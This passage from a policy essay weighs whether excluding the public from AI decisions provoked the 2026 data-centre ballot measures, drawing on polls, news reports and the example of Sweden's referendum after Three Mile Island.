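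The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in her 2002 Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, that the aim should be well-placed trust rather than more trust. An AI regulator with that aim would help the public discover its mistakes, for example by publishing dissents and incident records. Some of this information would reduce trust in the regulator, which would be an improvement if that trust was undeserved.

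Perceived legitimacy still matters in practice. A legislature will struggle to maintain a limit that most voters consider unfair, and companies will have less reason to obey a rule they expect the next Congress to repeal. Public opinion is also some evidence of normative legitimacy for those who think citizens should choose society's aims, but the evidence is weak when people have barely considered the question. When Verasight asked whether people trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge the safety of an Anthropic model, 56% said they were not familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion.

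### Whether excluding the public leads to cruder controls

Some supporters of public participation make a practical argument to companies unpersuaded by the moral one. They argue that if the public has no say now, it will eventually impose something worse. Frazier warns that mass opposition will grow while developers ignore the need for a "social license", or public consent to what they do. Wiblin predicts that after a severe enough incident, people might want to interfere with AI companies for the sake of it, and that informed groups would rally around a slogan such as "ban superintelligence".

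The best available test is the dispute over data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) counts 41 local measures in ten states on 3 November, 40 of which favoured new limits or requirements. According to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026), more than half began as citizens' initiatives rather than proposals from officials. Some measures required voters' approval for large projects, which suggests people wanted a say as well as fewer data centres.

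Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* reports that about three quarters of voters in the Ohio cities of Urbana and Hubbard supported outright bans on data centres. A Kansas measure imposed a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026).

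But many measures were fairly precise. Several applied only to projects above a limit, commonly 25 megawatts of electrical demand, or lasted for a short period, such as 180 days. Critics in the National Law Review argued that such numbers lack a clear technical basis and rely on outdated figures for the size of data centres. The computing power thresholds in Congress's AI bills, which specialists helped to write, face similar criticism, so badly chosen numbers are not unique to popular votes.

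Exclusion is only one explanation for the result. Voters had local reasons to object, including electricity bills, water use, noise and pollution. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) argues that higher electricity prices were their main concern and that anger about data centres added to wider anger about the cost of living. Opposition also rose sharply within about a year, although companies had been making decisions about AI without the public for much longer. Rising bills and new building projects fit that timing better than exclusion does.

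The congressional results are weaker evidence still. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, but in an NBC poll before the election, only 3% considered data centres the country's most important issue. CBS News' *Exit polls show how Democrats won in the 2026 midterm elections* (2026) describes the election as a referendum on President Trump in which the economy hurt his party. Reason reports that Democrats who emphasised data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who did not, perhaps because candidates of both parties had turned against data centres.

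Party loyalty explains much less about the local measures. In the October ABC poll, 58% of Republicans opposed a new data centre in their community, as did 81% of Democrats. To find out whether excluding residents caused the opposition, researchers would need to compare towns that consulted residents early with similar towns that did not.

The AI Policy Institute's survey suggests a narrower version of the backlash claim. Given a choice between a ban and a local data centre with no AI-specific rules, 57% of voters chose the ban. When the data centre came with safety standards and protection for jobs, 38% chose the ban and 47% accepted the data centre. People may choose a crude control because nobody has offered them a credible moderate one, whether or not anyone consulted them.

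That is a reason to have a workable law on scaling ready before a serious accident. An accident need not produce the harshest policy available, as Sweden's referendum after Three Mile Island showed. But the Swedes could reconsider their choice later, and a public that believed the next AI accident might do permanent harm would have much less reason to compromise.
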